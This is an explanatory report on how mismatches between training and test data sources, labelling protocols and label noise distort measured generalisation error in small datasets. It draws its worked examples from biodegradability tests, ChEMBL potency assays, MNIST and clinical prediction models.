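# How differences between training, validation and test sources distort measured generalisation error in small labelled datasets

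## What a held-out error estimates, and for which population

Generalisation error is a predictive model's expected error on new examples from a stated population. Nobody can compute it exactly, because that would take every example the population could produce. Researchers estimate it by holding back some labelled examples while they build the model, then counting the finished model's mistakes on them. The result is the held-out error. Estimation is fairly simple with plentiful data from one source, but harder when labels are scarce and the examples come from several sources (laboratories, hospitals, databases or collection protocols). The examples used to build the model may then differ in origin from those used to test it, and the held-out error depends on that difference as well as on the model.

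### Training, validation and test sets

A labelled example is an input with a known answer, such as a description of a molecule and a laboratory's finding on whether it biodegrades. A learning algorithm adjusts a model until its predictions fit the labels in a collection of examples called the training set. Because the model has been fitted to those labels, its error on the training set is a poor guide to its error on new examples. Researchers use a second collection, the validation set, to choose the kind of model, its complexity, when to stop training and what score counts as a positive. They keep the test set for measuring the error of the final model. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Model validation in machine learning*, add that a set someone monitors to decide when to stop training is development data, whatever it is called.

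The meaning of "validation" differs between fields, which can mislead readers. In medicine it usually means measuring how well a finished model performs, which is the purpose of the test set in machine learning, and "external validation" means doing so on a different dataset. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)* calls the term ill defined and its use inconsistent.

Woody Bledsoe made what may have been the first train-test split at Sandia Labs around 1960. Hardt and Recht (2021), in *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions*, describe how he received handwritten characters from 50 writers, trained his program on 40 of the writers and tested it on the other 10. His error of about 60 per cent was therefore an estimate for writers not used in training. If he had shuffled the characters without regard to who wrote them, he would have estimated the error on new characters mostly from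 writers already in the training set.

A separate test set takes examples away from training, which matters when there are only 100, so researchers use k-fold cross-validation instead. With k = 5, the researcher divides the 100 examples at random into five folds of 20, trains on 80, tests on the remaining 20, and repeats until each fold has served once as the test set. The estimate is the average of the five errors. None of the five models is the one the researcher finally trains on all 100 examples. Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021), in *Cross-validation*, proved for ordinary least-squares regression that the procedure estimates the average error of models fitted to other training sets from the same population, rather than the error of the model fitted to the researcher's own data. Hornung, Nalenz and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating machine learning models in non-standard settings*,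 expect the two errors to be similar. The choice of population matters more when the data come from several sources. Random folds of the pooled data normally contain every source, so the population is the pool itself.

Many of these tasks have imbalanced classes, so a model can get a low plain error by always predicting the more common class. If 20 of 100 chemicals biodegrade, a model that predicts "no" every time has an error of 20 per cent. Balanced error corrects for this by taking one minus the average of sensitivity (the share of actual positives the model correctly identifies) and specificity (the share of actual negatives it correctly identifies). The model that always predicts "no" has sensitivity 0 and specificity 1, so its balanced error is 50 per cent, the same as coin-flipping.

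### The error on a single source

Let f be a finished model and L(y, f(x)) the loss when the true label is y and the model outputs f(x). For plain classification error, L is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise. The error of f on source s is the expected loss on a random item from that source:

R_s(f) = E[L(y, f(x))], where (x, y) is a random item from s.

A test set of n items gives n losses, L_1 to L_n, and the held-out error is their average. The expectation of an average is the average of the expectations. If every item is a random draw from s, and the researcher settled on f without using any of them, then each loss has expectation R_s(f), and so does the average. In this sense the held-out error is an unbiased estimate: over many repetitions with fresh test sets, the results would centre on R_s(f). Any single result can still miss. With a true error of 10 per cent and 100 independent test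 items, the standard error is 3 percentage points. (Balanced error needs the same argument once for each class.)

If the test items come from another source, t, each loss has expectation R_t(f), and so does their average. As an estimate of R_s(f), the average is therefore biased by R_t(f) − R_s(f), which is zero only if the two errors happen to be equal. A larger test set from t would estimate R_t(f) more precisely but would not reduce this bias.

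The argument also fails if the test items influence f. If 20 models guess at random, independently of one another, on the same 50 test items, the best of them will typically show an error of about 37 per cent, though its true error is 50 per cent. Someone who picks that model and reports that figure has used the test labels to build f, even though no test item entered the training set.

The phrase "a random draw from s" raises a more basic worry. Raginsky and Recht (2026), in *Separating Geometry from Probability in the Analysis of Generalization*, point out that no one can verify, even in principle, the usual assumption that present and future data are independent draws from one infinite population. In practice, the case for this assumption has to rest on how people collected the items, not on the held-out error.

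### Three target populations

The target population is the set of examples people intend to use the model on, and to which the reported error should apply. When the data come from several sources, at least three populations could be the target.

If a hospital that supplied training data wants predictions for its own next patients, the target is new items from a source already seen, and the quantity to estimate is R_A(f), the error at that hospital. If several hospitals, all represented in the training data, will share one model, the target is a known mixture of sources with error w_A R_A(f) + w_B R_B(f) + ..., where each weight is a hospital's share of future cases. If a hospital that supplied no data wants to adopt the model, the target is a source never seen. When the developers do not yet know who will adopt it, the quantity to estimate is the average of R_s(f) over the sort of sources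 that might.

Suppose a team trains f on data from laboratories A and B, and f has a true error of 8 per cent on samples from A, 20 per cent on samples from B and 30 per cent on samples from a new laboratory, C. A shared service will receive a quarter of its samples from A and the rest from B, so the error of f there will be 0.25 × 8 + 0.75 × 20 = 17 per cent. The error to estimate is therefore 8 per cent for use at A, 17 per cent for the service and 30 per cent for use at C. The table gives the bias, in percentage points, for each pairing of test set and target.

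| Test items come from | Expected held-out error | Bias if the target is A | Bias if the target is the service's mixture | Bias if the target is C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8% | 0 | −9 | −22 |
| The service's mixture | 17% | +9 | 0 | −13 |
| C | 30% | +22 | +13 | 0 |

This report follows Baygin and colleagues in defining bias as the expected value of the estimate minus the error in the target setting, so a positive bias is pessimistic and a negative one is optimistic. Bias can be calculated only for a specified target. With the same model and test set, a held-out error of 17 per cent is unbiased for the service, too pessimistic for A and much too optimistic for C.

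The mixture of sources in the test set must also match the target population. If the team pools equal numbers of examples from A and B and splits the pool at random, the held-out error will centre on 14 per cent, which is not the error for any target population in this example. The team can easily correct this by weighting the separate errors for A and B by 25 and 75 per cent, because the test set contains both laboratories, but no weighting of the two gives the 30 per cent error for C. For balanced error, the weights apply within each class, so a laboratory that contributes most of the positives dominates the sensitivity.

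Sperrin, Riley and colleagues (2022), in *Targeted validation*, conclude that calling a model "validated" is meaningless without reference to a target population. They use the example of T-MACS, which predicts heart attack in patients who arrive at an emergency department with chest pain. Its developers built it on data from a hospital in Manchester. If one Manchester hospital plans to use the model, performance on that hospital's patients is what matters, and results from elsewhere add little. If a London hospital wants to use it, someone must test it on London patients. A roll-out across the UK would require data from many hospitals, with attention to how much performance varies between them. A separate test in Australia and New Zealand offers little evidence for any of these uses, though it would be very valuable to a hospital in Sydney.

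### Test sets that look too hard or too easy

In practice, a test on outside data can make a model look either better or worse than it is on other sources, although people often assume it can only err on the strict side. If C in the table had been an easy laboratory with an error of 5 per cent, testing there would have made the model look better than it is on A or B.

Handwritten digits provide a well-known example of a hard test on an outside population. In the late 1980s, the US Census Bureau wanted machines to read census forms, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) gathered handwriting from the Bureau's field staff. According to *Realistic Handwritten Multi-Digit Writer (MDW) Number Recognition Challenges* (2025), NIST also collected samples from 500 Maryland high school students to provide a challenging test from a new population. The original release used the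 staff's digits for training and the students' digits for testing. MNIST, the benchmark that grew out of this collection, mixed digits from both groups in its training and test sets to give them similar distributions.

A held-out error estimates the error for the mix of sources in the test set. In *Cold Case*, Yadav and Bottou (2019) traced the 10,000 MNIST test digits to their writers and found that students wrote 5,001 and just 48 Census employees wrote the other 4,999. The employees' digits are very clean and add little to the total error. A small neural network that Yadav and Bottou trained misclassified 0.82 per cent of the test digits, or about 82. If all of these were students' digits, the error would be about 1.6 per cent for students and zero for employees. The 0.82 per cent figure is right for an even mixture of the two groups, but few people are likely to need an estimate for that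 mixture.

The choice of test patients can make a medical model look better or worse than it would be on the patients it is meant for. Medical researchers often report the c-statistic, the probability that a model ranks a random patient who has the condition above a random patient who does not (1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance). *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) describes a test of ovarian cancer models at 17 centres. Every model did better at specialist oncology centres, with c-statistics of 0.90 to 0.95, than at other centres, with 0.85 to 0.93. A regional hospital that relied on the oncology figures would overestimate how well the models would work on its own patients. A test on outside data can also underestimate how well a model works on the original kind of patient. The median c-statistic of 104 cardiovascular models was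 0.76 in their development data and 0.64 on outside data. Adjusting for differences between the patients raised the second figure to 0.68, so about a third of the drop occurred because the outside patients were more alike and therefore harder to rank.

In *Rethinking external validation for the target population*, Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and colleagues (2026) studied Dutch data on deaths after heart valve implantation. They sorted outside patients by how closely each resembled the development data. In several settings, the model did poorly overall but as well as in internal testing on some subgroups. In others, its overall performance was acceptable but it failed in clinically relevant ways on particular subgroups. Poor results on unfamiliar patients may matter less if the model will be used in the original population, especially if the hospital can flag such patients when they arrive, but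 those patients are part of the target if it will be used in the outside population.

### Why the test set comes from somewhere else

When test data come from a different source than the training data, the reason is mostly cost. Hardt and Recht note that collecting data is difficult and expensive, and that practitioners can seldom draw a fresh sample for each model they want to try. In a small database, every example set aside for testing leaves one fewer to learn from. A team therefore uses its whole first database for training and tuning, then takes labelled test examples of the same kind from another hospital's records or an older compilation. Models that predict whether a chemical will biodegrade were developed and tested this way.

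Some journals require a paper that introduces a clinical model to include an external validation. Van Calster and colleagues question this rule, partly because it may encourage researchers to report one favourable setting. Sperrin and colleagues observe that researchers commonly choose external validation datasets for convenience rather than relevance. *Targeted Development and Validation of Clinical Prediction Models in Secondary Care Settings* cites a review by Wynants and colleagues in which 23 of 50 studies did not describe the population of intended use. When a dataset is chosen for convenience, the published figure is a fair estimate of R_t(f) for whichever source t had data available.

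### Matching the test to the intended use

In all these cases, according to Hornung and colleagues, the test data in each round should reflect the new observations the model will be applied to, and the training data should represent the whole dataset used to train the final model. An ordinary random split within a source is enough if the new items will come from that same source. A pooled split, which randomly divides the combined data, is enough for a known mixture of sources if the proportions are right. Baygin and colleagues also accept a pooled split when the model will be used on the same mixture of established sites, but say that it cannot support a claim about a new centre. That claim requires keeping whole sources out of training, which leave-source-out cross-validation does for each source in turn.

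The two halves of the principle can conflict. If a team has three sources and holds one out, it tests a model trained on only two. The final model, trained on all three, will probably do somewhat better on a fourth. With few sources, there is no fully satisfactory way to avoid this conflict.

Sperrin and colleagues argue that a thorough internal test may be enough, without outside data, when the development data already represent the target population, especially if the dataset is large. This argument applies less to small datasets. When no data from the target population exist, Sperrin and colleagues recommend describing how the test population differs from it, which they call the validation gap, and reweighting the test results towards the target where possible.

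Datasets collected independently can still miss the same part of the population. Dockès, Varoquaux and Poline (2021), in *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers*, give the example of patients with severe symptoms, who may be hard to recruit everywhere. If every hospital's dataset lacked them, a model could pass a test at each hospital without anyone having measured its error on the sickest patients.

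## How protocols and databases make the same task different

Source shift is any difference between sources in their inputs, labelling or class proportions. Two databases may both classify chemicals as biodegradable or not, yet present different tasks because their compilers chose different chemicals, recorded the structures differently or relied on different experiments. Some of these differences usually raise the error on a new source, while others can just as easily lower it.

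### Which items people chose to measure

Laboratories usually test what a project or regulator requires rather than a random sample. Suppose a model misclassifies 5 per cent of simple chemicals and 25 per cent of complicated ones. If simple chemicals make up 80 per cent of database A, the model's error on A is 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 25 = 9 per cent. If they make up 40 per cent of database B, its error on B is 17 per cent, even if both databases have flawless labels. The error is higher on whichever database has the larger share of difficult items. Moving to a new source probably raises the error more often than it lowers it, though, because models tend to do badly on kinds of item that their training set lacked.

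In drug discovery, chemists often make many variants of one molecule and test them together in one assay, a laboratory procedure for measuring a compound's effect. Schiebroek, Landrum and Riniker (2026), in *Balancing Data Quantity and Quality*, examined 422 such assays on 24 proteins. On a scale from 0 to 1, the median similarity between two compounds was 0.51 within an assay and 0.20 between assays on the same protein, which is close to the figure for random compounds. Models trained on the other assays ranked the compounds in a left-out assay poorly. The compounds in a typical test assay were also close in potency. Selecting compounds this way makes ranking harder, but it can also make the average size of a model's errors look small, because a guess near the middle of a narrow range is never far off.

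### How the inputs were recorded

Databases can describe the same item differently, and a model's input is that description. Benzoic acid has a molecular weight of 122 and its sodium salt has a molecular weight of 144, though both release the same benzoate ion in water. A model that classifies everything lighter than 130 as biodegradable would include the acid but not the salt. If database A strips the sodium from its records and database B keeps it, a rule learned on A will misclassify some of B's salts.

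If the model has an error of 10 per cent, and B's format reverses its answer on 5 per cent of the chemicals regardless of whether it was right, nine-tenths of those answers change from right to wrong and one-tenth from wrong to right. The error therefore rises by 4 points to 14 per cent. A change of format usually raises the error, because the model learned its rule from the other format.

Inconsistent recording can also lower the measured error. Many molecules come in several spatial forms, such as mirror images, and some records leave the form out. *CAPRICHO* (Araripe, Seal and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Tetko and colleagues in which merging records created duplicates of compounds registered both with and without a spatial form, and these duplicates inflated the models' scores. If one copy is in the training set and the other in the test set, the model has been trained on the answer.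 Ignoring spatial form altogether raises the measured error instead. Two forms with potencies of 8 and 6 become one input with two labels, so a model that predicts 7 is wrong by 1 both times.

### How common each class is

Ochiai, Nagai and Kaneko (2025), in *Machine Learning–Driven Design of Sustainable Polymer Membranes*, sorted biodegradation records by the test guideline each followed. Under the European method C.4-D, 14 of the 175 records (8 per cent) were classed as "readily biodegradable". Under the international guideline OECD 301 F, the share was about 35 per cent, as implied by the accuracy, precision and recall they report for one classifier. Both guidelines describe the same kind of experiment, so the gap probably comes from the chemicals tested and the number of days each record covers.

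A model with a sensitivity of 90 per cent and a specificity of 80 per cent in both collections can still have a different plain error in each. The error is 0.35 × 10 + 0.65 × 20 = 16.5 per cent where positives make up 35 per cent of records, and 19.2 per cent where they make up 8 per cent. If the sensitivity and specificity are swapped, the error falls from 13.5 to 10.8 per cent instead. Rarer positives raise the plain error when the model's error rate is higher on negatives than on positives, and lower it when the reverse is true. The balanced error is 15 per cent in all four cases.

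However, balanced error does not show a change that matters to users, which is how often positive predictions are correct. With the original sensitivity and specificity, 71 per cent of the model's positive predictions are correct in the collection with 35 per cent positives, but only 28 per cent are correct in the collection with 8 per cent. Balanced error also corrects only for class proportions. If the few positives in a collection are unusually hard to recognise, the sensitivity itself will fall.

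### When two protocols give different labels

A different labelling protocol changes what counts as the right answer. If two protocols disagree on 8 per cent of items, a model that perfectly reproduces the first protocol's labels has an error of 8 per cent under the second. Improving the model under the first protocol could not reveal or remove this error.

For an imperfect model with two classes, let e be its error under the first protocol and d the share of items on which the protocols disagree. A mistake on one of the disputed items is a correct answer under the second protocol, so the error there is

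e + d − 2 × (share of items that are both disputed and wrong under the first protocol).

With e = 10 per cent, d = 8 per cent and mistakes unrelated to the disputes, the model's error under the second protocol is 10 + 8 − 1.6 = 16.4 per cent. If its mistakes include every disputed item, the error instead falls to 2 per cent. This might happen if the first protocol produced careless labels and the model still learned the broader pattern correctly.

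### Ready-biodegradability tests

Regulators use ready-biodegradability tests to find chemicals that will break down quickly in the environment. *Test No. 301*, a guideline of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), offers six methods, known as the OECD 301 family. In these tests, a laboratory adds the chemical to a mineral solution as the only source of organic carbon, adds a small dose of mixed bacteria (the inoculum) and normally waits up to 28 days. The table combines descriptions of the methods from *Toward the future of OECD/ISO biodegradability testing* (Strotmann, Thouand and colleagues, 2023) with the bacterial concentrations listed for each in *Standard inocula preparations reduce the bacterial diversity* (Goodhead, Head and colleagues, 2013).

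| Method | Quantity measured | Pass level | Bacterial cells per ml | Main use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 301 A, DOC die-away | Dissolved organic carbon (DOC) removed | 70% | 10,000–100,000 | Soluble, non-volatile chemicals |
| 301 B, CO2 evolution | Carbon dioxide produced | 60% | 10,000–100,000 | Soluble, mostly non-volatile chemicals |
| 301 C, MITI (I) | Oxygen consumed | 60% | 10,000–100,000 | Soluble, non-volatile chemicals |
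| 301 D, closed bottle | Oxygen consumed | 60% | 10–1,000 | Volatile or toxic chemicals |
| 301 E, modified OECD screening | Dissolved organic carbon removed | 70% | About 100 | Soluble, non-volatile chemicals |
| 301 F, manometric respirometry | Oxygen consumed | 60% | 10,000–100,000 | Poorly soluble chemicals, volatile or not |

The percentages for oxygen and carbon dioxide are shares of the amount that complete breakdown of the chemical would consume or produce. These pass levels are lower because bacteria build some of the carbon into new cells, which removes it from the water without using oxygen or producing carbon dioxide. The 10-point allowance for this is only approximate. If bacteria take up 80 per cent of a chemical's carbon, turning 55 per cent into carbon dioxide and 25 per cent into cells, the chemical passes 301 A with 80 per cent removal and fails 301 B with 55 per cent, although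 both laboratories measured correctly. Strotmann and colleagues add that a fall in dissolved carbon shows only that carbon has left the liquid, whereas oxygen use and carbon dioxide production are clear signs of biodegradation.

The chemical must also reach the pass level within 10 days of the start of degradation, a condition called the 10-day window. A chemical that slowly reaches 65 per cent oxygen consumption by day 28 may fail for this reason. If one database records the official result and another applies a 60 per cent cut-off to the final figure, the same experiment will be labelled negative in the first and positive in the second.

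The table also shows that the choice of method depends on the chemical. Volatile chemicals are tested mainly with 301 D and 301 F, so if a model is trained on 301 A results and tested on 301 D results, both the labels and the kinds of chemical differ between training and test. The two error figures alone cannot show how much of the gap between them comes from each change.

### Bacteria as part of the protocol

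Depending on the method, the inoculum may come from activated sludge (the bacterial sludge of a sewage works), treated effluent, surface water, soil or a mixture. Before using it, the laboratory may let it settle, filter it, or aerate it for five to seven days. Goodhead and colleagues studied the effect of some of these steps on sludge from two sewage works in north-east England, using genetic fingerprints in which each band stands roughly for one type of bacterium. Untreated sludge gave an average of 26 bands. The liquid left after an hour's settling gave only one band that appeared at every dilution, and that band was absent from the untreated sludge. Filtering removed more than 97 per cent of the bacteria and changed the mix of types, but did not significantly change the number of types.

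Goodhead and colleagues then tested 4-nitrophenol, which has a long record of contradictory results. They found bacteria that could degrade it in the untreated sludge from both works, but detected none in the filtered samples. Filtering, a permitted preparation step, could therefore turn a positive result into a negative one, at least for this chemical in small test wells.

A low dose also leaves the result to chance. If a test bottle receives one capable bacterium on average, it has a probability of e⁻¹, or 37 per cent, of receiving none. Even if one such bacterium is always enough to degrade the chemical, two identical tests will disagree 47 per cent of the time. With an average of three capable bacteria, they will disagree 9 per cent of the time. This kind of error mainly makes degradable chemicals fail rather than persistent ones pass. For this reason, Strotmann and colleagues report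 that consistent positive results from valid tests generally override occasional negative ones. *Testing the biodegradability of difficult compounds* (Strotmann, Heipieper and colleagues, 2026) still describes high variation and false negatives in the ready tests and calls for much fuller characterisation of inocula.

Two databases have supplied much of the data for biodegradability models. BIODEG contains evaluated results from the American Syracuse Research Corporation, and MITI-I contains results from the Japanese test that became 301 C. Some chemicals appear in both, and a small subset of these have contradictory labels. Chemicals that degrade under other conditions tend to be labelled non-degradable in MITI-I in some cases, possibly because the high test concentrations poison the bacteria. A model that had learned BIODEG's labels perfectly would still make mistakes on MITI-I, mostly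 by predicting that chemicals degrade when they are labelled non-degradable. Modellers have often built a separate model for each database.

### Disagreement between potency assays

Drug potency is a better-measured case, because the public database ChEMBL contains many compounds that several laboratories have tested against the same protein. ChEMBL records two common measures. IC50 is the concentration of a compound that halves a biological response, such as an enzyme's activity. Ki is a dissociation constant that describes how tightly the compound binds to the protein. Researchers usually put both on a negative logarithmic scale, where a difference of 1 log unit is a factor of ten and 0.3 is a factor of two.

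Researchers pool IC50 values from different assays because most assays cover few compounds. In the ChEMBL release that Landrum and Riniker (2024) used for *Combining IC50 or Ki Values from Different Sources*, over 60,000 of the more than 85,000 IC50 assays covered fewer than ten compounds, and only 54 covered more than 500. To estimate how much error pooling introduces, they compared values for compounds measured in two assays against the same protein. Their minimal curation removed pairs with identical values, which were probably copies, and pairs exactly 3 log units apart, which were probably copies with a unit error. Their maximal curation also required the recorded details of the assays to match, among other conditions.

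| Measure and curation | Pairs more than 0.3 log units apart | Pairs more than 1 log unit apart |
|---|---|---|
| IC50, minimal | 64% | 27% |
| IC50, maximal | 48% | 13% |
| Ki, minimal | 67% | 30% |
| Ki, maximal | 69% | 32% |
| Ki, maximal, suspect assays removed | 58% | 25% |

Maximal curation discarded almost 99 per cent of the IC50 data in this comparison, so the improved figures are based on 26 assays and 340 compounds. The Ki results surprised Landrum and Riniker because Ki, unlike IC50, should not depend on the concentration of the substance that competes with the drug. They had to read the original papers to trace part of the problem to 32 assays of one human enzyme, which shared a corresponding author and sometimes gave inconsistent values for the same compounds.

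Assays still disagree when potencies are converted to "active" and "inactive" labels. With a cut-off at 6 (1 micromolar), Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, was 0.56 for IC50 after minimal curation and 0.87 after maximal curation. If half the compounds were active, the two assays would give opposite labels to 22 per cent and 6.5 per cent of compounds respectively, and a model that reproduced one assay perfectly would have those error rates on the other.

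Much of this disagreement has physical causes. Behnam, Cavalli and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding of Inconsistent Biological Data*, report that the IC50 of the drug boceprevir against a coronavirus enzyme changed fourfold with the buffer's composition. For a dengue virus enzyme, one inhibitor's IC50 changed 68-fold between two sets of conditions, while another's changed less than twofold. The substrate and its concentration were the same in each comparison. The average of the sensitive inhibitor's two results would not describe either experiment.

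### Checking consistency before merging

The dengue result also shows that comparing two assays on the compounds they share can mislead. If the only shared compound were the insensitive inhibitor, the assays would wrongly look interchangeable. Behnam and colleagues recommend using more than one reference compound, with each probing a different part of the protein's binding site.

Araripe and colleagues built a tool that flags doubtful ChEMBL records instead of deleting them, so users can measure how each problem affects agreement. In Ki data for 26 proteins, 24.8 per cent of 3,611 comparisons differed by more than 1 log unit. Removing several kinds of flagged record cut this to 9.1 per cent but left only 361 comparisons. With equivalent settings, 16.7 per cent of IC50 comparisons differed by that much, so Ki data were more consistent here, as chemists would expect. Some errors were clerical.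 For example, one source paper gives a compound's potency as 62 nanomolar, but ChEMBL contains both 62 and 0.062.

The tool also found 3,109 pairs with identical values in different documents, often because one paper had cited another's measurement. Adding these pairs to the 3,611 comparisons would cut the share of large disagreements from 24.8 to about 13 per cent, even though no new experiments had been done. Such copies make a merged database look more reliable than it is and can put the same measurement in both the training and test sets.

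Assay descriptions help explain some of the remaining differences. *Toward Assay-Aware Bioactivity Model(er)s* (2025) reports a mean absolute deviation of 0.83 log units among repeated measurements. Grouping assays by the text of their descriptions reduced this to 0.66. ChEMBL's curators have since added a field in which depositors can mark assays as comparable. According to *Integrating artificial intelligence and manual curation to enhance bioassay annotations in ChEMBL* (2026), only one antiviral project has used it so far, so it cannot yet help with most older data.

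*Matched pairs demonstrate robustness against inter-assay variability* (2025) compares the potency gap between two closely related compounds in one assay with the gap between the same two compounds in another. With minimal curation, the two gaps differed by more than 1 log unit in 12 to 15 per cent of cases, about half the rate that Landrum and Riniker found for single values. A gap combines two measurements, so if all the noise were random and independent, gaps would disagree more than single values. They disagree less, which suggests that a large part of the variation is an offset that shifts all the values in an assay together and cancels when one compound's value is subtracted from the other's.

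### Label noise and the lowest measurable error

Suppose each test label equals the true value plus random noise with standard deviation σ, unrelated to the prediction. The mean squared error against the labels is then the model's mean squared error against the true values plus σ². With σ = 0.5 log units, a perfect model has a measured root-mean-square error of 0.5, and a model whose real error is 0.6 has a measured error of √(0.36 + 0.25) = 0.78. The difference between two independent repeat measurements has a standard deviation of √2 × σ, so repeated measurements can be used to estimate σ.

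The rate at which two laboratories disagree does not by itself determine the lowest measured error a model can reach. If a share ρ of the test labels in a two-class task is wrong at random and the model's true error is e, the measured error is ρ + (1 − 2ρ)e, so a perfect model has a measured error of ρ. If two laboratories make independent random mistakes at the same rate and disagree on 8 per cent of items, solving 2ρ(1 − ρ) = 0.08 gives a measured error of 4.2 per cent for a perfect model against either laboratory. If the 8 per cent came entirely from a consistent difference in protocol, a model could instead have zero error against one laboratory and 8 per cent against the other.

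Offsets between assays can raise a model's error on another laboratory's data even when the model has learned all it could from its training data. For example, each laboratory might have its own fixed offset, with a standard deviation of 0.4 across laboratories, and each measurement might also have random noise with a standard deviation of 0.3. A model that has learned laboratory A's values perfectly, offset included, would then have an error of 0.3 on new measurements from A. On another laboratory's measurements, its error would typically be √(0.3² + 0.4² + 0.4²) = 0.64, which is more than twice as large.

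Measurement noise causes the most labelling errors near a cut-off. *Probabilistic Random Forest improves bioactivity predictions close to the classification threshold* (2021) gives the example of repeat measurements of 5.6 and 6.3, which fall on opposite sides of a cut-off of 6. If the noise is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.5, a compound whose true value is 6.2 gets the wrong label 34 per cent of the time, compared with 2 per cent for a compound at 7. A source with many borderline compounds therefore has a higher error floor than one with few, even if their laboratories are equally careful. The same applies to chemicals whose degradation is close to a 60 per cent cut-off.

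Estimating the noise limit requires repeated measurements, which are scarce. *SC3* (2026), a benchmark for predicting how well substances dissolve, contains 101,535 measurements, but only 746 combinations of substance and solvent have data from at least two independent sources. *SC3* estimates the noise limit from these combinations. People may repeat a measurement because a substance is popular or because the first result looked odd, so the noise in repeated measurements may not match the noise in the rest of a database.

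A model fitted to many noisy labels can average out their independent random errors and come closer to the true values than any single label does, although it cannot average out the noise in a test label. Schiebroek and colleagues therefore overstate the limit when they write that a model's accuracy cannot exceed the irreducible error in its training labels. In their experiment, training only on assays with matching conditions gave no meaningful gain over training on every assay for the same protein. But the stricter rule also roughly halved the training data and reduced the median disagreement only from 0.41 to 0.36 log units, so this result does not show that label noise is harmless.

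### When one source is cleaner than the other

Cleaning a database's labels changes the error that even a perfect model would score on it. Suppose a model has a true error of 5 per cent on two sources, and random mistakes affect 1 per cent of the labels in A and 10 per cent in B. By the formula above, its measured error is 5.9 per cent on A and 14 per cent on B. Source B looks much harder, though the model predicts the true labels equally well on both.

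Cleaning also tends to remove difficult items. Ochiai and colleagues deleted records when repeated tests of a chemical under the same guideline gave opposite verdicts. This is a reasonable way to avoid training on doubtful labels, but many of those chemicals probably lie near the pass level, where any model will make more errors. For example, two identical sources, A and B, might each contain 1,000 chemicals, on which a model has an error of 5 per cent for 900 clear cases and 40 per cent for 100 borderline ones, or 8.5 per cent overall. If A's compilers remove all the borderline cases, the model's error on A falls to 5 per cent, and B appears 3.5 points harder.

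Applying the same rule to both sources may not solve the problem, because conflicts can be found only where a measurement was repeated. *An Explainable Machine Learning-Based QSAR Framework for Predicting Thrombin Inhibitory Activity* (2026) uses a dataset that excludes 49 compounds whose Ki and IC50 values differed by more than 1 log unit. A compound with only one of these values could not fail that check. If source A has many repeated measurements and source B has almost none, the same rule will clean A thoroughly and leave B nearly untouched. Flagging doubtful records instead of removing them, as Araripe and colleagues do, lets a team calculate A's error with and without them. When B has no repeats, the error that includes A's doubtful records is usually the fairer one to compare with B's.

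## A worked case: predicting which chemicals biodegrade

Biodegradability modellers have used one small collection of Japanese test results since 2013. Mansouri, Ringsted and colleagues (2013), in *Quantitative Structure–Activity Relationship Models for Ready Biodegradability of Chemicals*, trained models on it and tested them on chemicals from the same database and from two others. Goh, Sakloth and colleagues (2019), in *Multimodal Deep Neural Networks using Both Engineered and Learned Representations*, pooled all three sources, drew a new test set at random and got a lower error. They attributed the lower error to differences between the sources, but it could also have come from averaging easier and harder test chemicals, or from chance.

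### The Japanese data and the external set

Mansouri and colleagues collected MITI test (301 C) results for 1,309 chemicals from the website of Japan's National Institute of Technology and Evaluation. They removed 254 chemicals. The largest groups were 91 salts, mixtures and other structures in several pieces, and 81 chemicals whose names and registry numbers did not match. They removed another 54 because the measured oxygen consumption contradicted the institute's classification, and 24 because repeat tests gave clearly different results on opposite sides of the pass level. When a laboratory had stopped a test before day 28, Mansouri and colleagues extrapolated the result. The final dataset had 1,055 chemicals, of which 356 were readily biodegradable.

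Mansouri and colleagues trained on 837 of these chemicals and kept a random 218 as a same-source test set. They also assembled an external set of 670 chemicals. They took 464 from a compilation by Cheng and colleagues (2012), leaving out every chemical already in the Japanese set, and the other 206 from Canada's Domestic Substances List. The Canadian authorities had classed these 206 as persistent and bioaccumulative (prone to build up in living things). Mansouri and colleagues inferred from this classification, rather than from a ready-biodegradability test, that the chemicals were not readily biodegradable, so all 206 are negatives.

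Although this set is called external, most of it was tested under much the same laboratory protocol as the training data. According to Simulations Plus' *Biodegradation Datasheet*, all 1,604 compounds in Cheng's compilation were tested with either the 14-day Japanese test or the 28-day OECD 301 C. Körner, Glüge and colleagues (2024) also report, in *Critical insights into data curation and label noise*, that the 1,440 compounds Cheng modelled were MITI-tested. So 69 per cent of the external set differs from the training data mainly in which chemicals it contains.

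Mansouri and colleagues used three standard methods: partial least squares discriminant analysis, a support vector machine and k-nearest neighbours, which classifies a chemical by the most similar training chemicals. They also combined the three, either by majority vote or by accepting a prediction only when all three agreed. The table gives their results in per cent, with balanced errors.

| Model | Cross-validation error | Same-source test error | External error | Sensitivity, same-source / external | Specificity, same-source / external |
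|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 14 | 15 | 17 | 81 / 75 | 90 / 91 |
| Partial least squares | 14 | 15 | 17 | 83 / 80 | 87 / 86 |
| Support vector machine | 14 | 14 | 18 | 82 / 74 | 91 / 91 |
| Majority vote | 11 | 13 | 17 | 82 / 76 | 92 / 91 |
| Unanimous verdicts only | 7 | 9 | 13 | 88 / 81 | 94 / 94 |

The last model has the lowest errors partly because it gives no answer for 15 per cent of the same-source test chemicals and 13 per cent of the external ones.

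The external errors are 2 to 4 points higher than the same-source errors. Mansouri and colleagues had expected a slight rise, because the external sources might use slightly different thresholds for calling a chemical biodegradable. The rise is uncertain, since for the majority vote it is about 4 points with a standard error of about 3.

### Where the extra external errors fall

Specificity hardly changed between the two test sets, while sensitivity fell by 3 to 8 points. All 191 biodegradable chemicals in the external set came from Cheng's compilation, so the Canadian chemicals cannot have contributed to the fall. Almost all of the measured rise in error therefore comes from chemicals tested under essentially the same protocol as the training chemicals.

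The shorter 14-day tests don't obviously explain the pattern either. A chemical that needs 20 days to reach the pass level is negative after 14 days and positive after 28. A model trained on 28-day labels would tend to call it biodegradable, which would count as a false positive against a 14-day label. That would lower specificity, but specificity did not fall. A more lenient threshold in Cheng's sources would fit the pattern better, as would biodegradable chemicals that look unlike the Japanese ones. Chance could also explain it, because the same-source test set has only 72 biodegradable chemicals, which gives its sensitivity a standard error of 4 to 5 points.

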